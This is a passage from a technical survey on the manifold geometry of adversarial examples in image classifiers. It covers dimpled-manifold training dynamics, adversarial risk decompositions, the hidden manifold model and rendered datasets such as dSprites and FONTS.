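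Shamir and colleagues show both phases on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Their network had 4,000 hidden units and fixed random output weights, and they trained it for 200 passes with weight decay. The boundary was very close to the data within a few passes, and the dimples formed later. At the end, the gradients at the training points were nearly perpendicular to the data, well beyond what chance would produce in codimension 1. When they retrained the network on the plane with adversarial examples, from the same initial weights, the dimples became deeper.

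#### Objections and replies

These experiments show the two phases clearly, but the explanation for the steep slopes is weaker. Fitting the labels requires the right h, and when the data lie on a linear subspace through the origin, the normal weights don't affect how h is learned. Melamed and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the dimpled manifold paper, later proved that normal gradients can be large, but in their result the large gradients come from the initial weights. The plane in the 2021 experiment was at height 0.5 rather than passing through the origin, so training could change the slope there.

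The clinging phase also depends on where the boundary starts. In the 784-dimensional example from the section on linear subspaces, the inputs have length 28. Before training, the output at a data point is typically about 0.7 and the normal slope is 0.69, so the boundary is only about 1 away. When training raises the output to 5, the boundary moves away from the data, to a distance of about 7. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that a random boundary in high dimensions starts much closer to the data than in their low-dimensional pictures, and they connect this with results like those of Gilmer and colleagues.

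Ilyas and colleagues (2019) instead attribute adversarial examples to features of the data that predict the label but people don't notice. They altered each training image until a network gave it a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network still classified many unaltered images correctly.

Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation. Suppose the original boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the other class. The attack moves each image a distance 2ε, to the other side of the boundary. A new boundary that stays close to the moved images, and bends by ε to fit their new labels, ends up close to the old one. They regard the two accounts as complementary and associate the unnoticed features with off-manifold directions. After the attack, the displacement normal to the manifold predicts the new label, so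 it is a feature that the new network can learn.

They name transfer as the main open problem. Perturbations made for one network often fool another with different starting weights. Experiments in codimension 1 can't address this, because both networks have the same single normal direction. In high codimension, the normal slopes that two networks keep from independent starting weights would be almost perpendicular, so a perturbation based on one network's slope should barely affect the other. Transfer therefore suggests that networks learn part of their normal sensitivity from the data, as in Haldar and colleagues' shifted clusters.

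### Splitting the risk

In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ask how much of a classifier's vulnerability they can explain by testing perturbations along the manifold and along its normals separately. They define adversarial risk as the share of data points for which some perturbation of length up to ε leads to a wrong label. In-manifold risk considers only perturbations that end on the manifold, and normal risk considers only those along the normal at the original point.

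Their theorem applies to any smooth, compact manifold and any ε small enough for nearest points to be unique. Under a mild condition on the decision boundary, the adversarial risk is at most the sum of

- the ordinary error rate,
- the normal risk at distance ε,
- the in-manifold risk at distance 2ε, and
- the share of points that pass both tests but are within 2ε of a manifold point that fails the normal test.

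The proof starts with a successful attack that moves a manifold point x by at most ε to x′. Let x″ be the manifold point nearest to x′. Since x is within ε of x′, x″ is too, so x″ is within 2ε of x. If x″ has the wrong label, it is an in-manifold error near x. Otherwise, the label changes between x″ and x′, along the normal at x″.

The last term in the sum can be almost all of the adversarial risk. In the example of a line segment below a boundary with n narrow dips, each 1/n² wide, the normal risk is 1/n. With 100 dips and ε = 0.1, the ordinary error and the in-manifold risk are zero and the normal risk is 1%, but the adversarial risk is 100%. The last term is the remaining 99%, so the bound holds with equality.

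If the normal risk is exactly zero, the last term disappears. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest training against normal perturbations alone, which might improve robustness without reducing accuracy. The example with the dips shows that a normal risk of 1% isn't low enough to guarantee anything.

Their experiments don't show a benefit from such training. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and training on random normal displacements on the unit circle, with each point labelled by the sign of its first coordinate. With perturbations limited to 0.3 per coordinate, the adversarial risk was 19.8% for all three. The ideal boundary, a straight line through the centre, has a risk of 19.4% because that share of the circle is within 0.3 of it, so the other two methods had almost no room to improve on ordinary training.

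On a plane in three dimensions, with a sine curve separating the classes and a limit of 0.5, the risks were 24.7% for ordinary training, 18.6% for adversarial training and 25.0% for normal training. The bound held but was about twice the measured risk. The measurements also contain errors. For ordinary training, the measured risk fell from 27.0% to 23.3% as the limit rose from 0.6 to 0.8, which could not happen with a single network and a complete search.

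*Manifold-driven decomposition for adversarial robustness*, the extended version from 2024, keeps the theorem and adds tests on real images.

### What is proved for curved manifolds

The risk decomposition, the bound on the volume of balls and the nearest-neighbour guarantee all hold on curved manifolds, but none of them shows how gradient descent affects a network's sensitivity in directions normal to such a manifold. Melamed and colleagues left that question open in 2023.

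Part of the answer follows from their own argument, which also covers data that curve within a linear subspace. On CIRCLES in codimension 500, the argument applies to 499 of the 500 normal directions at each point, but not to the radial direction.

When a normal direction lies within the span of the data, the data can completely determine a model's sensitivity along it. Suppose the correct output at each point on the unit circle is its first coordinate. The only linear model that fits this exactly is f(x) = x₁. Its slope along the normal is 1 at the point (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), regardless of the starting weights. The reference function, x₁/‖x‖, agrees with it on the circle but has a normal slope of zero everywhere.

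*Deep Networks and the Multiple Manifold Problem* (Buchanan, Gilboa and Wright, 2020) analyses training on two curved manifolds, but its guarantees concern points on the manifolds. Haldar and colleagues' theorem (2024) covers sensitivity that a network learns from the data, but for clusters around flat pieces. A theorem for curved manifolds would also have to account for how the normal directions change from point to point.

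## The hidden manifold model: networks that agree on the data and nowhere else

Like a circle or plane padded with zeros, the hidden manifold model has a high codimension. Padding leaves hundreds of directions perpendicular to the whole dataset, but the hidden manifold model usually leaves none. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model as a simple stand-in for image data. The paper's first version, from September 2019, compares pairs of networks that give the same answers on the data and unrelated answers elsewhere.

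### A curved surface from a random matrix

Each input starts as a latent vector c of d independent Gaussian numbers. A feature matrix F with d rows and D columns mixes them into D numbers, and a function f then acts on each number separately:

u = cF/√d

x = f(u)

The entries of F are about 1 in size, so each coordinate of u has a variance of about 1. A small fixed network, called the teacher, computes the label from c alone, so the label depends only on the position along the manifold.

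The tangent directions follow from the chain rule. Changing the latent factor c_r changes coordinate i of the input at the rate

f′(uᵢ)F_rᵢ/√d

So the rows of F span the tangent space at x after we multiply each coordinate i by f′(uᵢ). If f′ is never zero, we can get a normal vector by taking any vector perpendicular to all rows of F and dividing each coordinate i by f′(uᵢ).

For example, with d = 1, D = 2, F = (1, 2) and f = tanh, the data lie on the curve (tanh c, tanh 2c). At c = 0 the tangent is (1, 2). At c = 1 the slope of tanh is 0.42 for the first coordinate and 0.071 for the second, so the tangent is (0.42, 0.14), about 45° from the first. The tanh bends the curve so that it spans the plane, whereas a linear f would keep the data on a straight line.

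The same happens in higher dimensions for functions such as tanh, if no two columns of F are proportional. Polynomials can be an exception. With ten latent factors, f(u) = u + u² produces ten linear terms and 55 products, so the data span at most 65 of 784 dimensions.

In their main experiment, Goldt and colleagues used the sign function, which replaces each number with +1 or −1, so every input is a corner of a 784-dimensional cube. With ten latent factors, at most about 6 × 10²⁰ of the cube's 10²³⁶ corners can occur. These corners are isolated points, so they have no tangent space or normal directions in the usual sense. Exact normals require a smooth f, such as tanh(ku), which gives a nearly flat surface when k is small and approaches the corners when k is large. Changing k leaves d and D unchanged.

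### Two networks and two kinds of test input

Goldt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same binary classification task, starting from different random weights. Each network had one hidden layer of sigmoidal units, and the data had 10 latent and 784 input dimensions. After training, the researchers measured how often the two networks disagreed on new inputs from the hidden manifold model and on inputs made of 784 independent Gaussian numbers.

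When a one-unit teacher computed the labels from the latent vector, the two networks agreed on the data to within their test error. On Gaussian inputs, they disagreed more often as the number of hidden units grew, up to about half the time, which is the rate for two unrelated guesses between equally likely classes. Goldt and colleagues report the same pattern for networks trained on MNIST.

When a four-unit teacher instead computed the labels from the full input x, the two networks recovered the same function everywhere, including on Gaussian inputs. Low-dimensional inputs alone therefore do not produce the disagreement, at least when f is nonlinear.

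### The control with a linear f

With f(u) = u, the data lie on a ten-dimensional linear subspace. In this control, even networks trained on labels from the full input gave different outputs on Gaussian inputs. Goldt and colleagues explain that the data do not constrain the weight components outside the span of F, so each network keeps its own initial values for them.

The control shows a strong effect only if the starting weights are fairly large. Suppose a hidden unit computes w·x/√D and its value has variance 1 on the data. On average, only 10/784 of a Gaussian input's squared length lies in the data subspace, so the trained part of w typically contributes about 0.11 to the unit's value on such an input. Untrained weights with a standard deviation of 1 contribute about 1, far more than the trained part. With a standard deviation of 0.001, the value in the 2020 version of the paper, they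 contribute about 0.001, and the two networks would mostly agree.

This explanation does not apply to the sign function, because the data then span all 784 dimensions and every first-layer weight receives a gradient. Networks trained on full-input labels agree even far from the data, which confirms that such data can determine a function there. Networks trained on latent labels must therefore disagree for another reason.

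### What disagreement on Gaussian inputs measures

Gaussian inputs are far from the data. In 784 dimensions their typical length is 28, the same as that of the sign-function inputs, but the nearest possible data point is almost always more than 31 away, so even the origin is closer to the data. By comparison, two data points that differ in a single coordinate are only 2 apart. Gaussian inputs are therefore far outside the region where the nearest point on the manifold is a useful guide to the right label.

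The comparison therefore doesn't measure how steeply either network changes in directions normal to the data manifold. Two networks could both be flat in every normal direction near the data and still differ at a distance of 31. They could also agree everywhere and both be steep in normal directions. For instance, with a linear f, two networks that start with the same large weights outside the data subspace would have the same normal slope.

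Measuring normal sensitivity in this model would require a smooth f, so that the rescaled rows of F span the tangent space at each data point. The average normal share would be 98.7% by chance alone, so the absolute size of the normal sensitivity is again the better measure. ReLU, which Goldt and colleagues also tried as f, would work away from its kinks. Its slope is 0 wherever uᵢ is negative, so about half the coordinate axes are normal directions at a typical point.

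### Gaussian equivalence

The 2020 version of the paper adds a theory that predicts how a network learns on this data. It first splits f(u) into its average α, a linear part βu, and a remainder. For a standard Gaussian u, β is the average of u·f(u). For the sign function, α is 0, β is 0.80, and the remainder has a variance of 0.36.

A hidden unit adds up many coordinates of the input, and the remainders in different coordinates are only weakly correlated. Their weighted sum therefore behaves like Gaussian noise. Goldt and colleagues conclude that, as far as the hidden units are concerned, the input x can be replaced by

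α + βu + independent noise in every coordinate

where the noise has the same variance as the remainder. With a linear f there is no remainder and no noise, which is why the linear control behaves so differently.

This Gaussian equivalence holds in the limit where d and D grow in proportion, the number of hidden units stays fixed, and the network's weights do not line up too closely with F. Goldt and colleagues derived it by checking averages of products of up to four hidden-unit inputs, and left the proof for higher orders to future work. They then wrote equations for the test error of a network trained on a new example at every step. The predictions closely matched a simulation with 100 latent and 10,000 input dimensions. The equations also imply that the test error rises with d/D.

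#### How two networks can agree only on the data

The equivalence suggests how latent labels could produce the disagreement. Suppose one hidden unit in each network responds to the same latent factor. With 10 latent dimensions, 784 input dimensions and the sign function, a mean squared weight of 0.02 is enough to give this signal a variance of 1 on the data. Suppose each unit also has random extra weights outside the span of F, drawn separately for the two networks, with a mean squared value of 0.1.

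The extra weights have little effect on the data, where they act only on the noise and add 0.036 to the variance of the unit's value. On Gaussian inputs they dominate, adding 0.1 while the shared weights contribute 0.02. As a result, the two units' values have opposite signs on about 8% of the data and about 45% of Gaussian inputs.

The noise has enough variance for training to remove the starting values of such weights, so something else must maintain them. Goldt and colleagues' equations contain one candidate. When the network gets an example wrong, the training step adds a multiple of that example, including its noise, to the weights. This makes the squared weights grow in proportion to the squared error and the square of the step size. With labels computed from the full input, a large enough network can match the teacher exactly, so the error and this growth can both fall to zero. The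 latent label is not a simple function of x, so some error remains and training keeps adding random amounts to the weights.

This would explain the difference between the two kinds of label, but nobody seems to have tested it. A simple test would be to reduce the step size towards the end of training, which should lower the disagreement on Gaussian inputs if the explanation is right. Goldt and colleagues found that the final test error depends only weakly on the step size, but they measured that error on the data, so their result doesn't settle the question. The explanation also doesn't account for the effect of width. In their simulations, several hidden units of a wide network often learned to track the same teacher unit. If the random weights of those units were independent, averaging over them should reduce the disagreement, but in the experiment the disagreement increased with width.

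#### What the theory leaves out

The theory's predictions depend on f only through α, β and the variance of the remainder. The smooth, increasing function f(u) = 0.06u + 0.246u³ has the same three values as the sign function, up to rounding. The theory therefore predicts the same learning curves for both, although one gives a smooth ten-dimensional surface and the other a set of isolated corners. Adding real noise to the inputs only increases the variance of the existing noise term. The predicted learning curves are the same whether the data lie exactly on a manifold or are scattered around it, so they contain no information about normal directions.

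The equations do determine the average squared length of the whole input gradient at the data points. For a network that computes the sum of vₖg(wₖ·x/√D) over its hidden units, where g is the activation function and vₖ the output weights, this squared length is the sum over all pairs of units of

vₖvₗ g′(λₖ)g′(λₗ)(wₖ·wₗ)/D

where λₖ is the input to unit k. Goldt and colleagues' equations track the output weights, the products wₖ·wₗ/D and the joint distribution of the λₖ. The total is an upper limit on the squared normal sensitivity. Separating out the normal part would still require the tangent space, and with it the actual shape of f.

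The equivalence can also fail to describe the data accurately. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) examines how this happens in random-feature models when quantities grow as the square of the dimension instead of in proportion to it. The 2019 experiment had only ten latent factors, and 784 is well above 10², so the calculation with the two hidden units is only a rough guide.

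### When low dimension makes a classifier robust

If labels depend only on the latent factors, a classifier could in principle ignore the normal directions and become more robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, prove when this happens. Their inputs have the form x = f(Wz), where z is the latent vector and W is a D × d matrix. The slope of f must stay above some positive number, which rules out the sign function. In one version, the latent vectors of the two classes form Gaussian clusters around opposite points.

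They measure boundary risk, the share of points that a classifier gets right but that a perturbation of length at most ε can push across its decision boundary. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear f and the most accurate possible classifier:

- The classifier recovers z from x by least squares, then applies a linear rule to z. A push normal to the data leaves the recovered z unchanged.
- A push of length ε in any other direction moves the recovered z by at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any latent direction.
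- The density of a standard Gaussian is never above 1/√(2π), so at most a share ε/(σ√(2π)) of points are correctly classified and lie that close to the boundary.

If each input coordinate has variance 1 within a class and W stretches all latent directions equally, σ is √(D/d). For ε = 1 in 784 dimensions, the bound is 40% with 784 latent factors, 14% with 100, and 4.5% with 10.

The gain comes from the stretching, which turns a given distance between latent vectors into a larger distance between inputs while ε stays the same. Padding the inputs with zeros raises the codimension but changes neither σ nor the bound, so high codimension alone does not help.

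For a nonlinear f, even the most accurate classifier can be sensitive to normal directions, because it first applies the inverse of f to each coordinate. At c = 1 on the curve (tanh c, tanh 2c), the normal direction accounts for 84% of the squared length of the recovered latent factor's gradient, compared with 50% by chance. (The theorem doesn't cover this curve, because the slope of tanh approaches zero, but the formula for the classifier is the same.) The theorem limits the total slope of such a classifier but doesn't require the normal part to be small.

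#### The cost of normal weights

Other classifiers may not benefit from low-dimensional data. Javanmard and Mehrabi give the example of a classifier that uses only the sign of the first input coordinate. Their lower bound on its boundary risk at ε = 1 is 26% for all d and D.

They also derive a bound for any linear classifier on a linear subspace, which is the earlier bound divided by √s, where s is the fraction of the weight vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. With 10 latent factors in 784 dimensions, the bound is 4.5% if the weight vector lies entirely in the subspace. If s is at the chance level of 10/784, the bound goes back up to 40%, which removes the whole benefit of low dimension.

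Adversarial training removes the normal weights in this setting. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the worst perturbation of length ε reduces the score of the correct class by ε‖θ‖. A normal component makes θ longer without changing any output on the data, so it can only increase the loss, and the best solution has none. The term ε‖θ‖ shrinks normal weights, much as weight decay does.

The proof covers a linear f. In simulations with 300 training points in 100 dimensions, the boundary risk of adversarially trained linear classifiers also fell as the number of latent factors decreased, for a linear f and three nonlinear ones, including tanh.

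Javanmard and Mehrabi found a similar pattern in generated digits. They fitted mixtures of nearly flat Gaussian clusters to MNIST zeros and sixes, generated new images from the mixtures, and used the most accurate classifier for the fitted model. The perturbation that changed the classification of a six had a length of 22.6 with 1 latent dimension per cluster, 11 with 10, and 7 with 100. Each figure comes from one image. They designed the attack against a separate neural network instead of the classifier itself, so shorter perturbations may exist.

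#### Attacks that stay on the manifold

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies perturbations that change a classifier's decision but not the score that determines the true label. The inputs are x = Fz plus a little noise, with F now written with one row per input coordinate. The attacker changes the latent vector z, so each perturbation moves the input parallel to the data subspace.

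Normal weights have the opposite effect here, making a successful attack less likely to exist. The attacker never moves in a normal direction and so cannot exploit these weights, but noise in the inputs still passes through them and spreads out the classifier's scores. A typical input therefore ends up further from the decision boundary, although the decisions are no more accurate. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's setting, the attacker can push in any direction, including off the manifold, and the same weights make the classifier easier to fool.

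Vilucchio and colleagues also vary the number of input coordinates relative to the number of training examples. Over a moderate range, more coordinates reduce the share of points misclassified after an attack of this kind, including points that were already misclassified before it. But the share of points classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it stays about constant or rises slightly. With extremely many coordinates, both trends reverse. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on the same data showed the same qualitative behavior as the theory.

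*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) finds in experiments that classifiers built on Gaussian random features become more robust as the number of features grows. This calls into question an earlier theoretical result by Hassani and Javanmard that too many parameters reduce robustness. These classifiers have a random, fixed first layer, as do the models described by Vilucchio and colleagues' exact theory. That theory does not cover networks that learn their first-layer weights, as Goldt and colleagues' pairs did.

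## Rendered letters and shapes with known factors

The hidden manifold model uses a random matrix in place of the process that forms an image. A renderer carries out that process, computing the brightness of every pixel from a few numbers, such as a shape's position, size and angle. These numbers are the image's latent factors, so the factors are known exactly.

Researchers often use two datasets of this kind. dSprites contains 737,000 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one shape at a certain scale, orientation and position. 3D Shapes contains 480,000 colour images of an object in a room. Its factors are the hues of the floor, wall and object, the object's scale and shape, and the camera's orientation. Researchers mostly use both datasets to test whether a network can recover the factors from the images alone, as in *Variance Fingerprints* (2026).

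### From factors to tangent directions

Shape is a discrete factor, so it has no derivative, and each shape has its own data manifold. Each continuous factor contributes one tangent direction, which is the derivative of the image with respect to that factor. If every step of the renderer is differentiable, the chain rule gives this derivative exactly. Otherwise, a central difference between images rendered with the factor slightly lower and slightly higher approximates it.

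The method is older than these datasets. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review, traces it to work in 1992 and 1993 by Simard and colleagues, who made classifiers insensitive to known deformations of the input. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) describes a version for handwritten digits, in which infinitesimal rotations, translations and deformations of an image span its tangent plane and training penalises any change of output along that plane. Like Jacobsen and colleagues' tangent noise, this penalty leaves the normal part of the gradient unconstrained.

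Different factor values can produce the same image. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so four orientations give one image. *DSReg* (2026) therefore restricts dSprites orientations to a quarter turn. Tangents can be computed without this restriction because they depend only on neighbouring angles. Calculating the reach requires this or a similar precaution, because the calculation compares all pairs of images and would otherwise treat two copies of one image as separate points.

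### A sharp edge has no tangent

A simple one-dimensional image is a strip of length 1 that is white (brightness 1) to the left of an edge and black (brightness 0) to the right. The squared distance between two such images is the integral of their squared difference in brightness. If the edge moves by h, the brightness changes by 1 over a stretch of length h, so the squared distance is h and the distance is √h. Dividing the distance by h gives 1/√h, which grows without limit as h shrinks, so the image has no derivative with respect to the edge's position.

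If the edge is instead a ramp of width 0.1, along which the brightness falls evenly from 1 to 0, a small step h changes the brightness by about 10h over a stretch of about 0.1. The distance is then about 3.16h.

| Step h | Sharp edge: distance | Distance ÷ h | Blurred edge: distance | Distance ÷ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.031 | 3.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.00032 | 3.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0000032 | 3.2 |

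The direction also fails to converge. Two successive steps of the sharp edge change different stretches of the strip, so their displacements in image space are perpendicular, however short the steps are. With the ramp, successive small steps change nearly the same stretch, so their displacements point in nearly the same direction.

Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, studied two-dimensional images with sharp edges. When the factors change by a small amount, the distance between the images is at least a constant times the square root of that amount. If every change of the factors moves an edge, the manifold is therefore nowhere differentiable, and no other choice of factors makes it differentiable.

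Blurring the images restores the tangents, but the result depends on the amount of blur. For a disk that moves about the plane, Wakin and colleagues proved that the tangent planes at two small blur widths with ratio α differ by an angle whose cosine is

√(2α/(α² + 1))

Halving the blur width turns the tangent plane by 26.6°, and measurements on computed images gave 26.4°. Reducing the blur sixteenfold turns it by 69°. As the blur goes to zero, the plane keeps turning into new dimensions and never converges. A direction that is tangent at one blur width can therefore be largely normal at another, so a measurement of normal sensitivity on rendered images means little without the blur width.

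The blur also limits the reach. When a Gaussian blur of standard deviation s softens the one-dimensional edge, the path through image space has a radius of curvature of 0.75√s, by direct calculation. The reach can't exceed this radius, so it is at most 0.075 when s = 0.01. Dividing s by four halves the limit. The ramp's path has tangents but no finite curvature, because the ramp has sharp corners.

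Blur doesn't help where an edge appears or disappears. Wakin and colleagues give the example of a square sliding out of the picture. Two edges move before it reaches the border and only one moves afterwards, so the tangent turns abruptly by 45°. A cube seen exactly face-on is a stronger case. Tilting it forward reveals a different side from tilting it back, so the two one-sided derivatives differ. Three rotations then produce five relevant tangent directions instead of three. Such views are rare among all possible views of the cube, but a dataset that includes neatly aligned objects can contain many.

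Tangents from blurred images are still accurate enough to be useful. Wakin and colleagues used them to estimate the position of a disk in a 256 by 256 image. They started with a heavy blur, projected the error onto the tangent plane, corrected the position, and repeated the process with less blur. The initial guess was off by 0.15 in one direction and 0.19 in the other, on a scale where a pixel is 0.004 wide. After four steps, both errors were below 0.000001.

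### What the pixel grid adds

A real image has finitely many pixels, which stops the turning at the scale of a pixel but creates jumps. In binary images like those of dSprites, the renderer makes each pixel either black or white. Moving an edge by a tenth of a pixel usually changes nothing, but about one time in ten it flips a whole pixel. The derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the flips, so calculating it exactly would give no tangent.

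A better renderer sets each pixel's brightness to the share of the pixel that the shape covers. As the one-dimensional edge crosses a pixel, only that pixel changes, so the tangent points along that pixel's coordinate axis. When the edge reaches the next pixel, the tangent switches to a perpendicular axis. The data manifold is a staircase of straight segments that meet at right angles, so its reach is zero. A central difference centered at a corner gives a direction 45° from both segments.

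Blurring the shape before rasterizing it makes the path smooth, while blurring the pixels afterwards only softens the path's corners. With a pixel blur of standard deviation 0.8 pixels, for example, the tangent still jumps by about 48° each time the shape's edge enters a new pixel.

### Letters in a thousand fonts

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) used a differentiable renderer to study whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. Their synthetic dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. The renderer shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The latent factors are the letter, the typeface and the parameters of these transformations.

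They first attacked trained classifiers by changing the pixels freely. To measure each adversarial example's distance from the manifold, they searched for the factors whose image was closest to it. That image was almost always the original, so the distance was nearly the full length of the perturbation, which means the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold.

FONTS confirms that ordinary adversarial examples are off-manifold inputs. It doesn't show that classifiers are more sensitive in normal directions than in others, because random perturbations would produce the same result. Shifts, shears, scalings and rotations are all affine transformations, and an affine transformation of the plane has only six parameters. In 784 dimensions, a random perturbation therefore has on average at least 99.2% of its squared length in the normal directions, so its distance from the tangent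 space is about 0.996 of its length.

Stutz and colleagues then let the attack change only the latent factors, within a limit and without changing the letter, so every image it tried lay on the manifold and had a known label. The attack still found errors, but both these and errors on ordinary test images became rarer as the training set grew. The success rate of attacks on the pixels barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, and that robustness to unrestricted pixel changes is a separate matter that need not conflict with accuracy.

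This agrees with the theory for linear subspaces, where more data on the manifold provides no information about the normal directions. It also fits the results for concentric spheres, where a network that had reached the geometric limit could move errors further from typical points only by lowering its error rate.

If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, training on them should reduce the test error. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on the worst images the latent search could find, and the classifiers became more accurate on new images. Part of such a gain comes from the renderer, since every image it draws is a new example with a correct label, and even randomly chosen ones would help. This training includes no off-manifold inputs, so it does not directly penalize sensitivity in directions normal to the manifold.

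### dSprites and COIL-20 as geometric benchmarks

Koulakis and Seibold use rendered images to measure the geometry of the data manifold. They redraw dSprites with 16 values each for scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. With three shapes, this gives 196,608 images with an intrinsic dimension of 4 and an ambient dimension of 4,096. To avoid jagged edges, they rotate each shape on a grid four times as fine, average down to 64 by 64 pixels, and optionally apply a blur of 0.8 pixels.

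Their other dataset extends COIL-20, a collection of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. They keep 18 of the 72 views of each object and apply 16 rotations within the image plane and 16 scales, which gives 92,160 images with three factors. A computer generates the rotations and scales, while the turntable angle provides real changes of viewpoint.

Finite differences on these grids give the tangents and the volume of the manifold, and further differences give its curvature. Koulakis and Seibold checked their curvature estimates against exact values on spheres of two, three and four dimensions, a hyperboloid and a torus. With up to 20,000 points, their estimates were much closer to the true curvature than those of a general method from 2021, even though they chose that method's best setting at each point in hindsight. Their method has the advantage of using the known arrangement of the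 points.

The theory suggests that the reach is harder to estimate than the curvature. With four factors, halving the error takes about four times as many points for the curvature, but can take about 45 times as many for the reach.

No exact values exist for the images, so Koulakis and Seibold compared grids of increasing density. The volume changed little from one grid to the next, while the curvature and reach were less stable. Denser grids can make the estimates worse because, if the images stay at 64 by 64 pixels, the difference between two neighboring images is mostly rounding at the edges, and dividing by the tiny step between them magnifies it. They recommend raising the image resolution along with the grid density, and they offer a smoothing step for the estimates.

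Steps can also be too large. Sixteen orientations are 22.5° apart, so a point 10 pixels from the centre of a large sprite moves almost 4 pixels between neighbouring images. For an edge with a blur of 0.8 pixels, a central difference over 4 pixels each way points about 51° away from the exact tangent. The error for a whole sprite is smaller because parts of the outline nearer the centre move less. Splitting a classifier's gradient into tangent and normal parts would still require a finer set of angles.

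#### Fitting a surface to the images

In one of two applications, Koulakis and Seibold reconstruct the manifold from n sample images by fitting flat pieces to neighbouring samples, then measure the largest distance from a true image to the reconstruction. This distance should fall as a power of n. They compare the measured exponent for dSprites with those in two theoretical bounds, 1/d from Fefferman and colleagues and 2/(2 + d) from Genovese and colleagues. The table's last column gives the exponent that the square-root law for sharp edges would suggest, because neighbouring samples are about n^(−1/d) apart in their factors.

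| Number of factors d | Measured | 1/d | 2/(2 + d) | 1/(2d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Koulakis and Seibold conclude that 1/d is closer to the data than 2/(2 + d). That is true for three and four factors but not for one, and the two bounds are equal for two factors. With one or two factors, the square-root law fits much better than either bound. On a smooth surface, the error of a flat piece falls as the square of the spacing. This gives a power of 1 for a two-dimensional surface, and the measured powers were 0.91 for the sphere and 0.82 for the torus. So at this sample spacing, images of moving shapes may still behave as if their edges were sharp. This explanation is at best incomplete, because the fit is poor with three or four factors.

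#### Following the manifold through a network

The other application follows the manifold through the layers of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. In deeper layers, the curvature rose and the reach fell, so the manifold became more intricate and came closer to intersecting itself. The average distance between the manifolds of different shapes increased in layers closer to the compressed layer.

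One application concerns reconstructing a surface from samples, and the other concerns the internal geometry of an autoencoder. Neither measures how a classifier responds when an input is pushed off the manifold. Koulakis and Seibold mention classifiers only as future work.

### Small changes of camera and light

Classifiers can also fail on rendered images that lie on the manifold. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of three-dimensional objects in 11 categories. Each scene has one object, a plain background and one to four lights. The camera is described by ten numbers and each light by eleven, all sampled from the same distributions for training and test images.

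The intrinsic dimension is smaller than the count of these numbers. Three of the camera's numbers give the point it looks at, but moving that point along the line of sight does not change the image. Another three give the camera's upward direction, but only the tilt about the line of sight matters. The camera therefore has seven degrees of freedom, and a matrix of tangent vectors built from all ten numbers would have redundant columns.

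Madan and colleagues started from correctly classified images and searched nearby camera or light settings for an error. Their method, CMA-Search, needs no gradients. It tries a set of candidate settings, keeps those that bring the network closest to a mistake, and draws new candidates around them. The table shows how often it found an error, with networks ordered by their accuracy on new images of the training objects.

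| Network | Accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased convolutional network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Shift-invariant convolutional network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT transformer, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| ViT transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

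For ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, the changes averaged only 1.8% of the range for camera settings and 6.5% for light settings. Networks designed to ignore image shifts did better than the others but still failed in about half of the searches over camera settings. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that even shifting a photograph by one pixel can change a modern network's output.

The more accurate the network, the less often the search over camera changes finds a failure, apart from a difference of one percentage point among the transformers. This supports Stutz and colleagues' view that errors on the manifold are generalization errors. These networks also make many such errors. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random images, and Madan and colleagues found no region of camera or light settings where its errors were concentrated, so a search that tries many settings should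 often find an error. On the concentric spheres, by contrast, a network with no errors on millions of random points still had errors near almost every point.

#### What normal directions can't explain

Every image in these searches comes from the same renderer as the training data, so it lies on the data manifold. Explanations based only on inputs leaving the manifold, such as a decision boundary that lies close to the data or first-layer weights that never change, don't predict errors on these images. At least part of these networks' vulnerability must arise because they learned the wrong function on the manifold.

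The networks may also be sensitive in directions normal to the manifold, however. A small change of the camera can be a large step in image space, and such a step seldom stays in the tangent space of the starting image. When an edge with a blur of 0.8 pixels moves by one pixel, 83% of the squared change in the image lies along the starting tangent. When it moves by 4 pixels, only 23% does. The rest is normal to the manifold at the starting image, even though the final image is also on the manifold. A steep normal gradient at the starting image could therefore contribute to the error. Separating tangent from normal sensitivity would require the gradients along the whole path, but Madan and colleagues measured only the network's decisions.

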